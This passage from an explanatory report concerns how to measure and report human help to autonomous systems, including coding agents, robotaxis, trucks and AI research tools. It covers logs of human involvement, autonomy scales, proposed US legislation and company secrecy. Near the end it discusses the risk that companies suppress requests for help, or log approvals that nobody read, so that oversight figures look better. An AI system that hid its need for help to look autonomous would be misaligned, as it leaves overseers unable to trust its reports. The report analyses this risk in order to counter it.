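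Hickey also measured how much work the agents finished while he was silent. In the mathematics project, 43.0% of commits (saved sets of changes) came during stretches of at least an hour without a message from him, and 8.8% came during stretches of at least eight hours. The agents needed him more often in the compiler and hardware project, where 24.4% of commits came during stretches of at least an hour and only one commit came during one of at least eight hours.

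One advantage of these shares over the length of a coding agent's longest turns is that an agent sitting idle all night doesn't raise them. But they don't account for help given in advance. The longest silent stretch with any commits lasted almost 21 hours, but Hickey notes that the designs were fixed before such stretches began.

The ledger's largest gap is that it records time for only the last 13% of the campaign, after the agents had proved every headline theorem. Hickey writes that he "drove everything" in the first days, but there is no total for that period. He was also the only subject and kept his own records, although he published the method.

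Hickey counts his decisions for the whole campaign. He held 20 meetings with recorded rulings, took 7 irreversible steps such as purchases and submissions, and vetoed one design. A report needs to state the number of each kind of decision as well as the time they took, because a veto may take a minute and redirect days of work.

### Scoring the task, the code or the user's role

Several older proposals would supply parts of the minimum report. In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the development of Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework for robots and unmanned vehicles. ALFUS scores a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. Measures of independence include how often and for how long people interact with the system, and how many operators it needs.

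Using ALFUS would correct for autonomy figures that ignore difficulty. A robot that needs no help on an empty warehouse floor would no longer appear as autonomous as one that needs no help in a collapsed building.

Combining the three scores into one level can hide how much human help a robot needs. Suppose one robot scores 9 for independence, 2 for its mission and 1 for its environment, and another scores 2, 5 and 5. With equal weights, both average 4, although the first works alone on an easy job and the second needs constant help with a harder one. A report could use the mission and environment scores to describe the task and count human help separately.

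*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent without running it. A reviewer inspects the agent's orchestration code, the part of the harness that controls how the agent operates, and scores the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, where a developer can set an agent to ask for human input always, only when it is about to stop, or never.

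Reading such a setting takes far less work than watching thousands of runs, and the agent can't do any damage while someone reads its code. The method suits a regulator or buyer who wants to screen many agents before anyone uses them. But it shows what the code permits, not what people did. Two users of the same coding agent run the same code, even if one reads every request for approval and the other approves them all without reading. Inspectors also need access to the code, which many companies keep private.

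Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. To help set that level, evaluators could test how little user involvement the agent needs to reach a required standard.

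Certificates would add an outside check, which most companies' figures lack, but they would still describe the user's intended role rather than how often users step in. A certificate would be more informative if the issuer also required a minimum report from actual use, and if the certificate expired whenever the developer changed the model or the harness.

### Competing levels for AI research

Scales for AI research disagree about what a level should measure. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, defines its levels by who controls, carries out and validates the work:

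| Level | Role of people and AI |
|---|---|
| L0 | People do everything |
| L1 | People lead, and AI helps with tasks such as literature searches |
| L2 | AI carries out substantial parts of the research, and people verify them |
| L3 | AI leads, and people help when something is uncertain |
| L4 | AI completes routine research without people |

The survey places The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a written paper, at L2. The system covers most of the steps, but people still have to judge whether its results are valid.

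*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts systems by which parts of science they carry out. The classes are assistants, agentic systems for computational research, self-driving laboratories that choose and run physical experiments, and AI Scientists that combine all stages of the research cycle "with a specified degree of autonomy". Each project has to specify that degree itself, which would require something like the minimum report.

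Google DeepMind graded Aletheia's eigenweights paper A ("essentially autonomous"), but it would get quite different labels on these two scales. On the *AutoResearch AI* scale it would probably be L2, since people chose the questions and took responsibility for the answers. King would probably call Aletheia an agentic system. All three labels can be right, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about the others.

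One project can also span several levels. In Hickey's campaign, Lean validated the proofs without human review, so the overnight proof work looks like L3. Hickey ruled on the design work about once a day, so that part looks more like L2.

A project with several stages could report the AI's autonomy at each stage separately. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, nine core contributors rated how autonomously AI agents worked at different stages of the model's development. They gave higher ratings to experiments, monitoring and deployment than to the design of the architecture and learning algorithms. Separate ratings are more informative than one level for the whole project, but these are the contributors' opinions of their own project, not counts of how often people intervened.

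### What Congress has proposed

As of early December 2026, no published bill in Congress appears to require companies to report how often remote staff help driverless cars. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced forthcoming legislation on where remote staff may work, how much delay the connection may have and what qualifications staff need, along with "robust reporting requirements". The announcement did not specify what companies would report, and the bill's text does not appear to be public.

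In January, Markey had already introduced another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced in the House in July 2025. It would require reports of miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The stoppage reports would cover some cars that got stuck, but not a car that received advice and kept moving.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create a federal database of serious crashes and require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The mileage reports would provide the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate of human help per mile, but not a count of how often humans helped.

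A bill on commercial vehicles (Office of Representative Fong, 2025) would add definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistance" to federal rules. Shared definitions would partly address May Mobility's complaint that the companies' figures aren't comparable, but they would not require anyone to publish a figure.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a more recent House framework that would have a committee advise on standards for data and record-keeping. The committee would also consider how many automated trucks one remote person "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety". It would almost certainly need to know how often the trucks need help, and for how long, to recommend a number, so this may be the most likely route to a federal count of that help.

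A California bill would set rules on remote assistants, local incident technicians and data management, with civil penalties for violations (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, April 2026). The state already requires reports of stalled driverless cars, but not of all remote help.

### Trade secrets, cost and hidden requests

Companies have an interest in keeping some of this information private. Competitors could use a breakdown of requests by situation to see where a car struggles, and a monthly rate to see how quickly its software is improving. The minimum report needs neither, because one annual figure for the whole fleet, published with a six-month delay, would reveal much less and still let the public compare companies.

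Some claims of secrecy are also too broad. Waymo lists the ratio of remote operators to vehicles as confidential, but the same letter gives about 70 agents and over 3,000 cars, so anyone can estimate the ratio. Waymo also objects specifically to giving the data in a letter that others may publish "without legal assurance of proper protections", which leaves room for a confidential filing with a regulator. That would help the regulator set rules, though the public still couldn't check a company's claims.

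All seven driverless car companies told Markey that they already log or record remote assistance, so cost is a weak objection to reporting it. May Mobility regularly searches its database of interactions for poor decisions, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Coding agents and support chatbots also produce logs automatically.

Help that leaves no digital trace, such as a student straightening a cup in a robotics laboratory or a developer rewriting code by hand, takes more work to record. A laboratory could record it in a random sample of runs instead of all of them. If it watched 200 of 5,000 runs and saw people help in 20, it could report that people helped in about 10% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%. That is precise enough for most comparisons.

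A more serious risk is that companies will suppress requests for help to improve their figures. A full report reduces this incentive because suppressing requests tends to increase other events that the report counts. For example, Aurora says its trucks pull off the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre if nobody answers a request. A truck that no longer requested help might pull over more often, and a report that included stops would show the increase.

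This works only if someone checks the outcomes, for example by asking customers who went silent with a chatbot whether they got help. Regulators can also weaken the incentive by using request counts to plan staffing and choose cases to investigate, without penalising companies for high counts.

A company that wants to reassure regulators about human oversight may also prefer to report many approvals, including ones that nobody read. The report should therefore give both the number of approvals and the minutes people spent on them. Ten thousand approvals in one hour, for example, would average about a third of a second each.

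### What all fields can share

The minimum report lets readers see what each figure counts. It doesn't rank systems, because no single scale can rank a robotaxi, a robot arm and a theorem prover by autonomy. Some of its parts can be the same in every field: the minutes people spent, the number of runs with any help, what the helpers could do, the excluded runs, and the names of those who recorded and checked the result. Hickey's rule that exclusions need proof would also work in any field.

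Each field has to define what counts as a run, because a taxi trip, a drawer opening and a proof attempt have little in common. It also has to define success and decide how to describe difficulty. Acceptable failure rates vary too, since 1% may be excellent for a shopping assistant but unacceptable for a truck.

Researchers in each field also have to decide what counts as help and what counts as ordinary participation. A passenger who chooses a destination isn't helping the car to drive, but a mathematician who chooses the question may have done a large part of the work. A report on AI mathematics should therefore describe how people chose the question, even if they gave no help afterwards.

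Minutes of human help can be compared as a measure of time spent, but not of how much the help contributed. A remote agent may spend 20 seconds telling a car which lane is closed, while a mathematician may spend 20 seconds suggesting a method from a neighbouring field and may have supplied the idea behind the whole proof. A report on an AI proof therefore has to include what people typed, as interaction cards do, or come from a test that allows no help during the run, as First Proof's does. For robotaxis, counts and minutes are usually enough, but investigators need the exact words when something goes wrong, as with the school bus in Austin.
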